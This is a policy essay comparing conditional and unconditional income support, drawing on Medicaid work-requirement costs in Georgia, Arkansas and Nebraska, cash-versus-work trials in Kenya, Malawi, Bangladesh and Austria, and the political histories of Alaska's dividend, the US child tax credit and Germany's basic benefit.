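GPB (2025), the state's public broadcaster, reports that 15,427 people had enrolled since the programme began, so administration cost about $3,500 per enrollee and care about $1,700. The federal government paid nearly 90 percent of the administrative costs. The audit also left out $27 million that the consulting firm Deloitte earned for marketing the programme.

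Georgia argues that most of this was start-up cost. The Highland County Press reports that about $50.8 million went on changing the state's eligibility and enrolment system, which doesn't have to be done every year. State officials also told the auditors that a legal fight with the Biden administration had raised costs by 20 to 30 percent, though the audit contains no evidence for this. Taking out the full 30 percent would still leave about $1.60 of administration per dollar of care. Administration fell from 96.5 percent of spending in fiscal 2023 to 58.8 percent in 2024, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Federal watchdog report on Georgia's Medicaid program raises concerns about administrative costs*, a copy of an Associated Press story. The 2024 share still means $1.43 of administration for each dollar of care.

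Arkansas spent less, with an estimated cost of about $26 million to set up its requirement, according to a 2019 GAO report. That is roughly $360 for each person subject to the requirement and $1,450 for each person who lost coverage. A year of health insurance costs more than $1,450, so the policy could have saved public money within a year, but largely by ending coverage for people who were entitled to it.

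### What other payments cost to run

The Georgia ratio is extreme. The other figures below are round numbers based on government budgets before the pandemic.

| Programme | What officials check | Administration per dollar paid | Administration per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Pathways | Income, 80 hours of activity | $2.08 | $3,500 per person ever enrolled |
| Unemployment insurance | Work record, reason for job loss, job search | About 10 cents | About $500 a year |
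| Supplemental Security Income | Age or disability, income, savings | 7 to 8 cents | About $500 a year |
| Alaska dividend | Residence | About 1 cent | Under $20 a year |

Supplemental Security Income is a federal cash benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. Recipients don't have to seek work, yet the program costs nearly as much to run per dollar of benefits as unemployment insurance, because officials have to assess disabilities and track income and savings. Removing a conduct condition, such as a duty to seek work, would therefore save less than many people expect if the income test stayed.

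Only the Alaska dividend, which goes to nearly every resident, avoids both kinds of checking. Its low administrative cost is an advantage, but a small one next to the cost of the payments themselves. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, 2 million of them displaced workers. Paying 1,000 a month to the displaced workers costs 24 billion a year, plus 2.4 billion for administration at 10% of payments. Paying every adult costs 1,200 billion, plus 12 billion for administration at 1%. Some of the 1,200 billion would come back in tax from people with good incomes, but saving on administration is a poor main reason to choose a universal payment.

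Small cash pilots don't help much with this comparison, because their budgets usually include recruitment, surveys and research staff that a permanent programme wouldn't need.

### How often to check

The cost of checking depends heavily on how often people have to report. Suppose an agency pays 1,000 people $1,000 a month each on condition that they train or look for work. Fifty of them stop doing either, at times spread evenly over the year, and keep getting the money until their next report. Each report costs the agency $15 to process. The other 950 meet the condition, but at each report, each of them has a 1 percent chance of forgetting the form or filling it in wrongly and losing a month's benefit.

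With yearly reports, someone who stops complying keeps receiving payments for six months on average. The average falls to a month and a half with quarterly reports and half a month with monthly reports.

| Reports a year | Cost of processing | Paid to people breaking the rule | Total cost | Benefit withheld by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 300,000 | 315,000 | 9,500 |
| 4 | 60,000 | 75,000 | 135,000 | 38,000 |
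| 12 | 180,000 | 25,000 | 205,000 | 114,000 |

Moving from yearly to quarterly reports is clearly worth doing, because it costs 45,000 and prevents 225,000 in improper payments. Moving from quarterly to monthly costs another 120,000 and prevents only 50,000 more. Processing costs rise in proportion to the number of reports, while each increase leaves fewer improper payments to prevent. Under monthly reports, about 11 percent of the people who follow the rule also lose at least a month's money during the year, compared with 4 percent under quarterly reports.

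Claimants lose the money in the last column, but the agency's accounts show it as lower spending. If the agency subtracts it from the total, monthly reporting looks cheaper, at 91,000 compared with 97,000 for quarterly reporting. An agency that judges its checks by how much they reduce benefit spending can therefore check too often, even if no one intends to cut off people who qualify. The table also leaves out claimants' time. If each report takes an hour, monthly reporting takes 12,000 hours a year.

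The best interval between checks depends on the numbers used. Monthly checks could pay for themselves if more people broke the rule or if reports cost less to process. There is a strong case for some checking, because a duty that nobody checks may have little effect, as Tacoma's honour system suggests. Most American job-search reviews paid for themselves, but they typically involved one meeting rather than a monthly form. Finland's activation model, which checked every three months, roughly broke even.

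The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of American legislation, expects about 10 percent of the adults covered by Medicaid's expansion to lose coverage at their first six-monthly review (Hong and Hopkins 2026, *The role of nonfinancial factors*). Of those who lose coverage, it expects officials to find 30 percent ineligible. The other 70 percent will lose it for procedural reasons such as missed paperwork. Some of them will also be ineligible, because people who know they no longer qualify often don't reply. The share of correct removals is therefore above 30 percent, but nobody knows by how much.

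### The 2025 law

In July 2025 Congress extended work requirements to Medicaid and widened the SNAP time limit to cover adults up to 64 and many parents of teenagers. PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026) explains that the Medicaid rule applies in states that expanded the programme to more adults and in a few with similar schemes. WNYC's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules* reports that the rule covers about 20 million people. From January 2027 they have to work, volunteer or join a work programme for 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time, unless they are exempt.

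People can also qualify by earning at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A state that already has access to payroll records can confirm those earnings without asking anyone for a form, so this is one of the cheapest ways to check a conduct condition.

The CBO expects 2.9 million people to lose Medicaid in 2034 because they neither meet the requirement nor qualify for an exemption. Hong and Hopkins report that the CBO expects another 2.8 million to lose coverage because of the extra steps in the process, even though they meet the requirement or are exempt. These mistaken losses would make up nearly half of the total. Some of the people who lose Medicaid will find other insurance, and the CBO estimates that 5.3 million more people will be uninsured, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

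Supporters of the law cite savings of about $325 billion over ten years. Much of that would come from the 2.8 million, so the figure overstates what the government would save by removing only those who break the rule. The federal health department has also published a brief suggesting that the requirements could lift 1.6 to 2.9 million people out of poverty. Besser (2026), in *Comments from Richard Besser, MD, on Medicaid Work Requirements Interim Final Rule*, cites two former heads of the office that produced the brief, who say its estimate depends on "completely unrealistic assumptions". Besser runs a health foundation that opposes the requirements, but the brief is also hard to reconcile with the older trials, in which programmes that spent heavily on services raised employment and left average incomes roughly unchanged.

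The law gives states $200 million to set up the checks, according to Axios' *Medicaid work rules coming nationwide, echoing Arkansas rollout* (2025). That is about $10 per person covered, far less than Arkansas or Georgia spent. States can also claim other federal money for administration and share designs and suppliers, so their costs per person should be lower than Georgia's. They are still hiring more staff and contractors, and CBS News reports that six plan to use AI to process documents and match data.

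Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement early, applying it to new applicants in May 2026 and existing members in July. Its Medicaid director said the state could confirm work or an exemption for 74 percent of people from data it already had, according to Becker's *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*. By September the state had denied or ended coverage for at least 1,090 people. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that 92 percent of those who lost coverage at renewal had failed to send information the state asked for. Galewitz (2026) states his conclusion in the title of his article, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*.

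The figure doesn't quite prove that, because someone who isn't working and isn't exempt has little reason to return a form, and the state would record that person as a paperwork failure too. The people who kept their coverage provide better evidence. Of the 2,449 members renewed because they met the requirement, 97 percent had earned at least $580 a month. Of all those who stayed, 61 percent were exempt, mainly because they were parents or in poor health. The system seems to work tolerably well when the state can find people in its own records.

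Nebraska's early coverage losses will probably grow. The state is accepting people's own declarations at first but plans to demand more proof later, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families expects this to increase losses. Another 4,434 applicants didn't get coverage for reasons the state recorded only as "other", and some of them may have given up on the forms.

On 13 November 2026 CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, let states wait until July 2027 before removing anyone for failing the work requirement. States have until 11 December to decide, and those that accept will still assess everyone during the delay. The delay lets them find out how many people their data can't identify before anyone loses coverage, which Arkansas didn't do.

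Workers who have just lost a job are among the hardest to check this way. While Ruth was employed, the state could have seen her wages in the payroll data and asked her for no further proof. Once she was laid off, her earnings would disappear from that data, and unless she was exempt she would have to prove that she was studying, volunteering or on a work programme. Brookings' *How would implementing an Arkansas-style work requirement affect Medicaid enrollment* makes a similar point about recessions. Arkansas enforced its rule when unemployment was 3.7 percent or less, and with higher unemployment states could confirm fewer people's work automatically.

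## Cash compared with paid work

People who favour work requirements often argue that work does people good whatever it pays. The Arkansas and Georgia figures can't test this because they record who kept health coverage and who had a job, not how work affected people. A better test is to pay some people for working and give others the same money without the work. Researchers have tried versions of this in Kenya, Malawi and Bangladesh, and an Austrian town has offered jobs to all its long-term unemployed. Work improved wellbeing in Kenya, Bangladesh and Austria. But nearly everyone in these trials chose to work, so the results are stronger evidence for offering jobs than for cutting off support to people who refuse them.

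### Sorting lentils in Nairobi

For *Workfare, Wellbeing and Consumption*, Bhanot, Han and Jang (2018) recruited 432 people living below the poverty line in Kawangware, an informal settlement in Nairobi. On each of ten weekdays, participants spent an hour in a hall and received supermarket vouchers worth 200 shillings, slightly more than most of them earned in a day. One group separated a mixture of rice and lentils into cups. A second group waited. To imitate a tedious welfare office, staff told them that the vouchers took time to process and sometimes called them up to sign a sheet of paper. A third group also waited, but could spend half its vouchers only on staple foods.

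The people who worked reported better wellbeing on nearly every measure than those who waited for the same vouchers. Bhanot and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating from effects of this size. Each group also had its own hall throughout the trial, so a more pleasant room or friendlier staff could explain part of the gap.

The bigger limitation is that the comparison group had to sit in a hall, whereas someone on an unconditional benefit can spend the hour at home, with friends or looking for a job. The trial suggests that pointless work is better than pointless waiting, which is a good reason not to make claimants sit through empty appointments. It doesn't show whether work is better than free time.

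A trial in Malawi had the same limitation. Kate Ambler and Susan Godlonton invited people to one-day events and paid all 352 who came the same amount, according to IFPRI, a food policy research institute. Some had to sort newspaper articles by theme and copy them out, while the others waited to answer a survey. In phone calls over the next three weeks, the two groups reported spending the money on similar things. Those who had worked spent more in total in the first week, and did less work on their own farms and household businesses. Ambler and Godlonton suggest that this group was using the money to look for paid jobs, but call this speculative. Bhanot and colleagues found no large effect of working on spending either, so these studies give little support to the idea that people use money differently when they have earned it.

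### A part-time job in the Rohingya camps

The best evidence comparing work with cash comes from camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) divided 745 adults into three groups by lottery. One group got a job for eight weeks. About three days a week, they walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. The second group got the same money for answering a weekly survey. The comparison group got only a small fee for the survey. Unlike the people waiting in Nairobi, the cash group could spend their time as they liked.

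Everyone offered the job took it. On an index covering depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures, the workers scored 0.21 units above the comparison group. The cash group scored 0.06 above it, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers were 10 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be depressed, and 5 points less likely to have moderate or severe depression. The severity of their depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that another study found after a year-long mental health programme in the same camps.

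The workers said they felt better, and they also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are harder to fake to please an employer. To check whether they felt better because they hoped the job would lead to another, Hussam and colleagues gave a random selection of workers a certificate for their CVs. It made no difference to their wellbeing.

At the end, 69 percent of the workers were willing to work another week for no pay. Of these, 77 percent would still do so if it meant giving up an easy activity that paid 200 taka (about $2.50), as much as the average participant had in savings. That means about 53 percent of all the workers would give up money in order to work. The paper's summary puts this share at 66 percent, which seems closer to the share who would work for no pay.

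The benefits may not have reached everyone. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2021) reported that the benefits were concentrated among men, who made up about 70 percent of the sample.

### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

Marienthal, a settlement south of Vienna, lost its only factory in the Great Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied how unemployment affected people there, and their 1933 book became a classic. In October 2020, the regional employment service began offering a job to everyone in the surrounding municipality, Gramatneusiedl, who had been out of work for at least nine months. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates the scheme, which ran until March 2024.

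Participants first had about eight weeks of training. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, tailoring and renovation. They earned the minimum wage set by collective bargaining, about €1,500 a month, and could work part-time if they had health problems or other obligations. People on unemployment benefit had to attend the training. They could turn down the job without a sanction, but nobody did.

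Because everyone eligible would get an offer, Kasy and Lehner couldn't keep a permanent comparison group in Gramatneusiedl. They matched the first 62 participants into 31 pairs by age, sex, education, health and work history, and a lottery decided which member of each pair started four months earlier. In February 2021 they compared the early starters, many of whom had work by then, with the others, who were just beginning their training. For longer-term effects, they compared participants with similar unemployed people in three other towns. They used a weighted average of several towns to estimate what unemployment in Gramatneusiedl would have been without the scheme. The lottery gives the more reliable comparison, but only for the first few months.

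People who started early had an average income of €1,280 a month, against €888 for those still waiting. They also scored 0.73 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, against 0.58. Anxiety and depression did not clearly change. Social inclusion was 0.24 higher, but only 43 people answered, so the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no effect. A separate index measured six benefits people can get from a job.

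| Benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Gain among early starters | Chance of a gain this large if the scheme had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.09 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.06 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.05 | 17% |

Relief from money worries accounts for nearly a third of the total gain, and cash could have provided that relief without a job. Kasy and Lehner doubt that an extra €390 a month explains effects this large. Their view is plausible but untested, because the trial had no group that got the same income without working.

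The next survey, in February 2022, gives their view some support. Participants then reported incomes only about €136 a month higher than those of unemployed people in the other towns, but they still scored 0.13 higher on the six benefits. The evidence isn't strong, because only 30 percent of the people contacted in the other towns answered. Kasy and Lehner's cost figures also show a much larger average income gain, €390 a month through 2022.

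Over the three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 in the other towns. Most of the difference came from subsidised jobs, but unsubsidised employment was also slightly higher, at 198 days against 169. Short-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl did not noticeably rise, so there was no clear sign that the scheme crowded out other jobs. The scheme provided a wage, a workplace and a team of social workers, but raised public spending by only 28 percent, from €850 to €1,092 a month per person, because the government would have paid most of the money in benefits anyway.

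### Purpose and company, or relief from idleness and stigma

After the Marienthal study, Jahoda argued that work provides five things besides money: a structure for the day, contact with people, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Other psychologists thought that unemployment hurts mainly because poverty leaves people unable to plan their lives. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review of what earlier research implies for a future with less work, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) conclude that both views are partly right.

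The trials provide little evidence that work makes people feel better by giving them purpose or company. The lentil sorters in Nairobi didn't know why they were sorting lentils, and the people who waited were free to chat. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the social side of the camp job or its usefulness to the community improved how people felt. Workers did feel more valuable to their families. The cash group brought home just as much money, so this feeling seems to have come from earning it.

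In rich countries, the stigma of unemployment may do more harm than the boredom. Chan and colleagues cite research in which unemployed people felt about as good from day to day as people with jobs, but were much less satisfied with their lives. They also describe a German study in which unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Across Europe, depression fell by 23 percent when people passed the early retirement age, which gave them a respectable reason for not having a job but no work or new company.

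The results from Marienthal also fit this pattern. In February 2021, people there who were still waiting for their jobs already rated their social status higher than unemployed people in the other towns did, and those who had started early rated theirs no higher than those still waiting. Being about to start a job may have been enough to raise people's view of their status.

If stigma is a large part of the problem, a benefit could help people by giving them a recognised role or harm them by treating them as shirkers. A sense of purpose may still matter more over years than over weeks. Sociologists who interviewed participants in the Marienthal scheme concluded that its success depended on offering meaningful work suited to each person's health and circumstances, but they had no comparison group.

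### Made-up work and compulsory work

A government without enough useful jobs to offer might create useless ones. Of the four trials, only the Nairobi trial tested how plainly useless work affects wellbeing, and it required just ten hours of work in total. A person who sorts lentils for a year may well come to find it humiliating, especially if she used to run a claims department. To test this, researchers would have to assign people to useful or useless work at the same pay for many months, which none of these trials did.

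The trials provide even less evidence about compulsion, because people in Bangladesh and Marienthal could refuse the job and keep whatever they had been living on. Under a work requirement, they would lose that income if they refused. Chan and colleagues find that choice matters a great deal. People who retire willingly usually do well, while those pushed out of work fare more like the unemployed. Mothers at home who wanted a job were worse off than mothers who worked only for the money but wanted to be at home. Other differences between the groups may explain some of this, since illness forces many people to retire, but these findings are a reason to doubt that compulsory work would bring the same gains.

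High take-up also weakens the case for making work compulsory. If a job is good enough that everyone accepts it, a sanction adds nothing. In the camps, sanctions would mainly have affected the third or so who wouldn't work for free, and they presumably benefited least from the job.

### Malawian schoolgirls who failed the condition

*Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) reports a trial in Malawi that compared cash conditional on school attendance, unconditional cash and no cash. The trial followed 2,284 girls and young women who were in school when it began. For two years, families in some areas received about $10 a month, part of it paid directly to the girl. In the conditional group, a girl who attended less than 80 percent of school days in a month lost the next month's payment.

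Conditional cash did more to keep girls in school. Unconditional cash reduced dropping out only 43 percent as much, and girls under the condition read English better. But unconditional cash cut the share of girls who had ever been pregnant by 27 percent and the share who had ever married by 44 percent, while conditional cash had no clear effect on either. All of that benefit went to girls who had left school, and the condition cut off payments to those girls.

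Cash improved girls' mental health less when it was conditional on school attendance. Baird, de Hoop and Özler (2011), in *Income Shocks and Adolescent Mental Health*, found that unconditional cash reduced the share of girls in psychological distress by 14 percentage points, and conditional cash by 6. In the conditional group, parents received $4 to $10 a month, and each extra dollar raised the share in distress by 3 points. If the 6-point improvement applies at the average payment of $7, girls whose parents received $4 gained about as much as those with unconditional cash, and girls whose parents received $10 gained nothing. A teenager has a lot to worry about when her family's payments depend on her attendance, and a household benefit that depends on one adult's job search might put similar pressure on that adult.

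Distress also rose among girls in the same areas who received no offer. Both the benefits and the harm largely disappeared once the payments stopped. Schemes that pay people displaced by AI but not their neighbours who lost work for other reasons could cause similar distress among those neighbours.

### From refugee camps to laid-off professionals

The Rohingya had fled ethnic cleansing, and Bangladeshi law barred them from formal work. Only 11 percent had worked in the month before the trial, 78 percent showed signs of depression, and they spent an average of eight waking hours a day on leisure, including napping and sitting idle. Daniel, the actuary, would have a home, the internet and far more to do, so an extra two and a half hours of activity would probably matter less to him. He might also find it degrading to count his neighbours for a small wage, whereas in the camps almost any job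 was a rare privilege.

A displaced worker might still suffer in ways the refugees did not. Chan and colleagues report that unemployment hurts more in countries where people feel a strong duty to work, and less when a person's partner or neighbours are also out of work. AI might therefore be hardest on people if it displaces only a minority of workers. If most people stopped working, the stigma could fade. But hardly anyone in the refugee camps had a job, and people there still gained a great deal from getting one, which suggests that being out of work could hurt even where it is normal.

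Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would fall well short because it replaces only the pay. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, since their review left out basic income trials. Still, many people with money seem to want work. In American and Swedish studies they cite, 85 to 89 percent of lottery winners kept working, and many of the Swedes took unpaid leave or cut their hours. An unconditional benefit would leave Daniel free to do the same if he could find an employer.

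The participant in Marienthal most like him was Werner V., a 60-year-old with several degrees who had sent off more than 600 applications in three years. He believed he seemed too old, too expensive and overqualified. Under the guarantee he began archiving Marienthal's history with the local museum, and he called the scheme extremely valuable. It took a training company, social workers and a cooperative town council to find suitable work for a few dozen people like him. Finding it for thousands of actuaries and call-centre staff at once would be much harder. At €1,500 a month, many of them would still struggle to pay a mortgage.

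## Which income programmes survive politically

The Marienthal job guarantee ended in March 2024, and most of the payments in the other trials also stopped on a fixed date. A worker who loses her job to AI in ten years will need a programme that still exists then. Trials can't show which kind of programme lasts, so the evidence comes from the histories of a few programmes and from survey experiments on what voters will support. Neither conditions on recipients' conduct nor universal coverage has reliably protected a programme. Legal guarantees and the source of funding seem to matter at least as much.

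### Deserving recipients or many recipients

One theory holds that voters support people who seem to deserve help. Ruth, the call-centre worker, looks deserving if she lost her job through no fault of her own and is plainly trying to find another. Requiring her to search for work reassures taxpayers that she is trying. Dropping the requirement saves her some trouble, but it may lose the public support her benefit depends on.

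The other theory is that broad coverage protects a programme, because cutting a payment that nearly everyone receives takes money from most voters. The sociologists Korpi and Palme argued in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998) that countries which targeted benefits most narrowly at the poor redistributed less, since few voters had a reason to defend the budget. Later research found a weaker relationship.

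A programme can satisfy both theories, as state pensions do, so the useful cases are those that satisfy only one or neither.

| Programme | Conduct condition | Who gets it | Source of money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska dividend | None | Nearly all residents | Returns on a state oil fund | Paid every year since 1982, with large cuts since 2016 |
| US child tax credit, 2021 version | None | Most families with children | Federal budget | Monthly payments stopped after six months |
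| US cash welfare since 1996 | Work or related activities | Some poor families with children | Fixed federal grant and state money | Still running, with about half the real funding |
| German basic benefit | Job search, appointments | Poor households | Mostly the federal budget | Softer sanctions from 2023, harsher ones from July 2026 |

### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income in a permanent fund, and the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026) puts the total paid at close to $32 billion. From 1983 to 2015, a formula in state law set each year's amount. According to *How does the PFD belong to you?* by the Alaska politician McCabe, the formula took a five-year average of the fund's income and gave about half to residents.

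After the price of oil fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of Alaska's dividend in 2016, cutting it from about $2,052 to $1,022. Juneau Empire's *Alaskans bemoan sum of PFD* quotes his explanation that the state had lost over 80 percent of its income in two years. A state senator and two former lawmakers sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court held that the constitution doesn't guarantee the dividend and that the legislature has to approve it each year. In 2017 residents got $1,100 instead of more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017).

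Politicians have negotiated the amount ever since, often at the end of budget talks. In 2018 they also began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services, and Brooks reports that it now covers 50 to 60 percent of state operations in an ordinary year. Bohrer (2025), in *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*, reports a 2025 dividend of $1,000, when the old formula would have produced about $3,800. Paying that larger amount to some 600,000 recipients would have cost about $2.3 billion, far more than the $1.4 billion cost of the education department. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but consumer prices have more than tripled since, so the 2025 payment bought less than a third as much.

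The dividend's defenders have two main arguments. McCabe thinks it protects the fund, because voters notice a smaller cheque sooner than they notice politicians spending the savings. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that cuts fall hardest on middle- and lower-income families. This follows because a family of four lost about $11,200 in 2025 compared with the old formula, whatever it earned, and that is a much larger share of a cleaner's income than of a surgeon's.

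Voters seem to have some influence. Brooks notes that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in others. The 2022 dividend was a record $3,284. In 2026, another election year, nearly 600,000 people were due $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). But in 2024 the state House rejected a constitutional guarantee, the Juneau Empire reported. Walker, who is running for governor again, now wants to end the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 (ten years of dividends at the 2025 rate), according to Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*.

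Opponents of Alaska's dividend have had little evidence that it reduces employment. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found no effect on the share of people in work, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours while others took jobs created by dividend spending. Trials with scattered participants would not detect such job creation.

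Alaska's history partly supports the coverage theory. Broad coverage has probably saved the dividend from abolition, but it didn't stop politicians from paying only about a quarter of the amount set by the formula. The source of the money better explains when the cuts came. For more than thirty years, nobody had to pay a tax or give up a service to fund the dividend. Once the state needed the fund's earnings for schools and health care, the dividend became one of many expenses they had to cover. The dividend has also stayed small, and a payment of $1,000 a year would replace less than 3 percent of Ruth's old wage.

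### Six months of monthly payments for children

The United States has had a child tax credit since 1997. Before 2021 it was worth up to $2,000 a child, but the poorest families got little or nothing because the amount depended on their earnings. In March 2021 Congress raised it for one year to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones, and gave the full amount to parents with no earnings. From July to December the government paid half of it in monthly instalments, which reached about 60 million children.

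Child poverty, on the official measure that counts taxes and benefits, fell to 5.2 percent in 2021 and rose to 12.4 percent in 2022, after the expanded child tax credit payments lapsed. The end of other pandemic aid accounts for part of the rise. Every Republican senator opposed the bill that would have extended the payments, so the Democrats needed all fifty of their own votes. Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support it because he objected to the cost and had wanted parents to work to qualify.

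This counts against the theory that broad coverage protects a programme, since most American families with children received the money. Perhaps six months was too short for parents to start relying on it. Alaskans, by contrast, had collected dividends for 34 years before Walker's veto.

The older child tax credit, which still depends on earnings, fared better than the 2021 version. In 2025 Congress raised it to $2,200 and tied it to inflation. That fits the deservingness theory, but cost explains the outcome about as well, because the 2021 version cost roughly $100 billion a year more than the one it replaced. The 2021 law already had an expiry date and its supporters had a one-vote margin, so a single senator's doubts about deservingness or cost were enough to let it lapse.

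### Work duties and shrinking welfare

American cash welfare did not thrive after 1996, which suggests that imposing duties on recipients does not protect a programme politically. That year, Congress replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which required many parents to work or take part in related activities and generally limited federally funded aid to five years. Some reformers expected voters to become more generous once recipients had to work.

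The programme still exists, but the share of poor families with children who receive cash from it fell from about 68% in 1996 to about 21% by the early 2020s. Because this is a share of poor families, a fall in poverty can't explain the drop. The federal grant has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year while prices have roughly doubled. States can also spend the grant on other things, and only about a quarter of the programme's money now goes on basic cash assistance.

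Soss and Schram (2007), in *A Public Transformed?*, found little sign that work requirements had made the public more willing to help the poor, as reformers had predicted they would.

The funding rules probably did more damage to cash aid than the work duties did. Before 1996, the federal government paid a share of whatever states spent on cash aid, so its contribution rose automatically in a recession. Under the fixed grant, states have to find the money themselves if they help more families, and they can spend elsewhere what they save by turning families away. Some food stamp recipients have also had work duties since 1996, but the federal government pays for the benefits and adjusts them to food prices, and the programme still reaches around 40 million people. Cash benefits had also been losing value for two decades before the 1996 law, so work duties weren't the original cause of the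 decline.

Duties may make a programme easier to end, because sanctions and paperwork reduce the number of recipients and so leave fewer people to defend it. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which required training and reached few workers, lapsed in 2022 with little opposition.

### Germany softens its sanctions, then hardens them

Germany has changed its basic benefit for jobseekers twice in four years. In 2023 Bürgergeld, or citizens' allowance, replaced Hartz IV and generally softened the penalties. A first breach of duty reduced the standard benefit by 10 percent, rising to 30 percent for repeated breaches. *Grundsicherung neu justiert* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that parliament replaced Bürgergeld on 5 March 2026 and that most of the new rules took effect on 1 July.

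A first breach of duty now cuts the benefit by 30 percent immediately, about €169 a month for a single person on €563. According to guidance from Germany's federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, someone who complies later gets the full benefit back, but only after the cut has lasted at least a month. Missed appointments can also lead to a 30 percent cut for one month. Someone who misses three in a row without good reason counts as unreachable and loses the entitlement.

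In *Neue Grundsicherung* (2026), the labour ministry (BMAS) gave a moral reason for the change: "Solidarity goes in both directions." The government also gave a financial reason in its Bundestag bill, estimating that 100,000 fewer recipients would save about €850 million a year, or €8,500 each. That would be a fall of about 2 percent, since some 5.2 million people were receiving the benefit in November 2025, according to IamExpat's *German cabinet agrees to replace Bürgergeld with Neue Grundsicherung*. The Greens and the left-wing party Die Linke put forward Bundestag motions against stigma and sanctions. In *Ciao, Bürgergeld!* (2026), Sanktionsfrei, the campaign group behind HartzPlus, accused the government of knowingly breaking the constitution.

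The official evaluation of the 2023 law was still unfinished when the government drafted its replacement (IAB, 2026), so new evidence can't have been the main reason for the reversal.

The reversal is consistent with the deservingness theory, because support for Bürgergeld fell sharply soon after its duties became lighter. But the government also raised the benefit by about 12 percent in both January 2023 and January 2024, while the economy was stagnating. Voters could have been objecting to the softer sanctions, the larger payments or the total cost, and we can't separate these explanations using one country's history.

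The benefit itself survived, and tuenews (2026) reports that the standard rates didn't change in 2026. Germany's Constitutional Court has ruled that the state must secure enough for people to live on with dignity, so parliament can change the duties much more freely than it can abolish the payments. Alaska's court found no such guarantee for the dividend. A legal right therefore explains the German benefit's survival better than the duties attached to the benefit or the number of people who receive it.

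### Cancelled pilots and state bans

Pilots are easier to stop because few people depend on them. In 2017 Ontario began paying a guaranteed income to about 4,000 poor people, in what was planned as a three-year pilot. Recipients did not have to work, and the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar they earned. A new government cancelled the pilot in July 2018, although its party had indicated during the campaign that it would let it finish. The minister responsible called it expensive and said it discouraged work, but the cancellation also ended the study that might have tested her claim.

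Finland's trial ran for its planned two years, and the government did not extend it. The government had already introduced the stricter activation model before any results were available.

In the United States, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota passed laws in 2023 and 2024 to stop cities and counties from running guaranteed income programmes. In 2024 the Texas Supreme Court blocked a plan by Harris County, which includes Houston, to pay $500 a month to about 1,900 poor households. Legislators who backed the bans objected mainly to giving people money without requiring work. Cost is a weak explanation, since charities or temporary federal money paid for many of the pilots. The bans are some of the clearest evidence that the lack of a work requirement can itself attract opposition, even when a programme is small and cheap.

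### What voters respond to

Survey experiments can vary one feature at a time, unlike historical comparisons. For decades the General Social Survey has asked some Americans, chosen at random, whether the country spends too little on "welfare", and asked others about "assistance to the poor". Agreement is typically over 30 percentage points higher with the second wording.

Whether an income programme survives politically depends partly on how people picture its recipients. In *Crowding Out Culture*, Aarøe and Petersen (2014) described a man on benefits to Danes and Americans. Some read that he was healthy but unmotivated, others that he had been injured at work and wanted to return. Danes were more generous than Americans when they knew nothing about him, but given either description, both gave much the same answers. This supports the theory that people's support for welfare depends on whether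 recipients seem deserving, though a displaced worker's history might make her seem deserving enough without a monthly record of her job search.

Support for imposing duties on recipients also shifts with the arguments people hear. In a May 2025 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, 68 percent of adults favoured work requirements in Medicaid. Support fell to 35 percent when respondents heard that most people on Medicaid already work and that many could lose coverage over paperwork. It rose to 79 percent when they heard instead that the savings could help pay for old and disabled people. Both arguments will circulate in any campaign, so a poll that omits them is a poor guide to how long a policy will stay popular.

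Funding can change opinions just as much. In one Finnish survey, support for a basic income dropped from about 70 to 35 percent once people heard that income taxes would have to rise. Taxing companies instead doesn't necessarily win voters over. In 2024 fewer than a quarter of Oregon voters backed a plan to tax large companies' sales and pay every resident about $1,600 a year. A similar share of Swiss voters had supported a basic income in 2016. In October 2025 Hamburg's voters rejected even a pilot.

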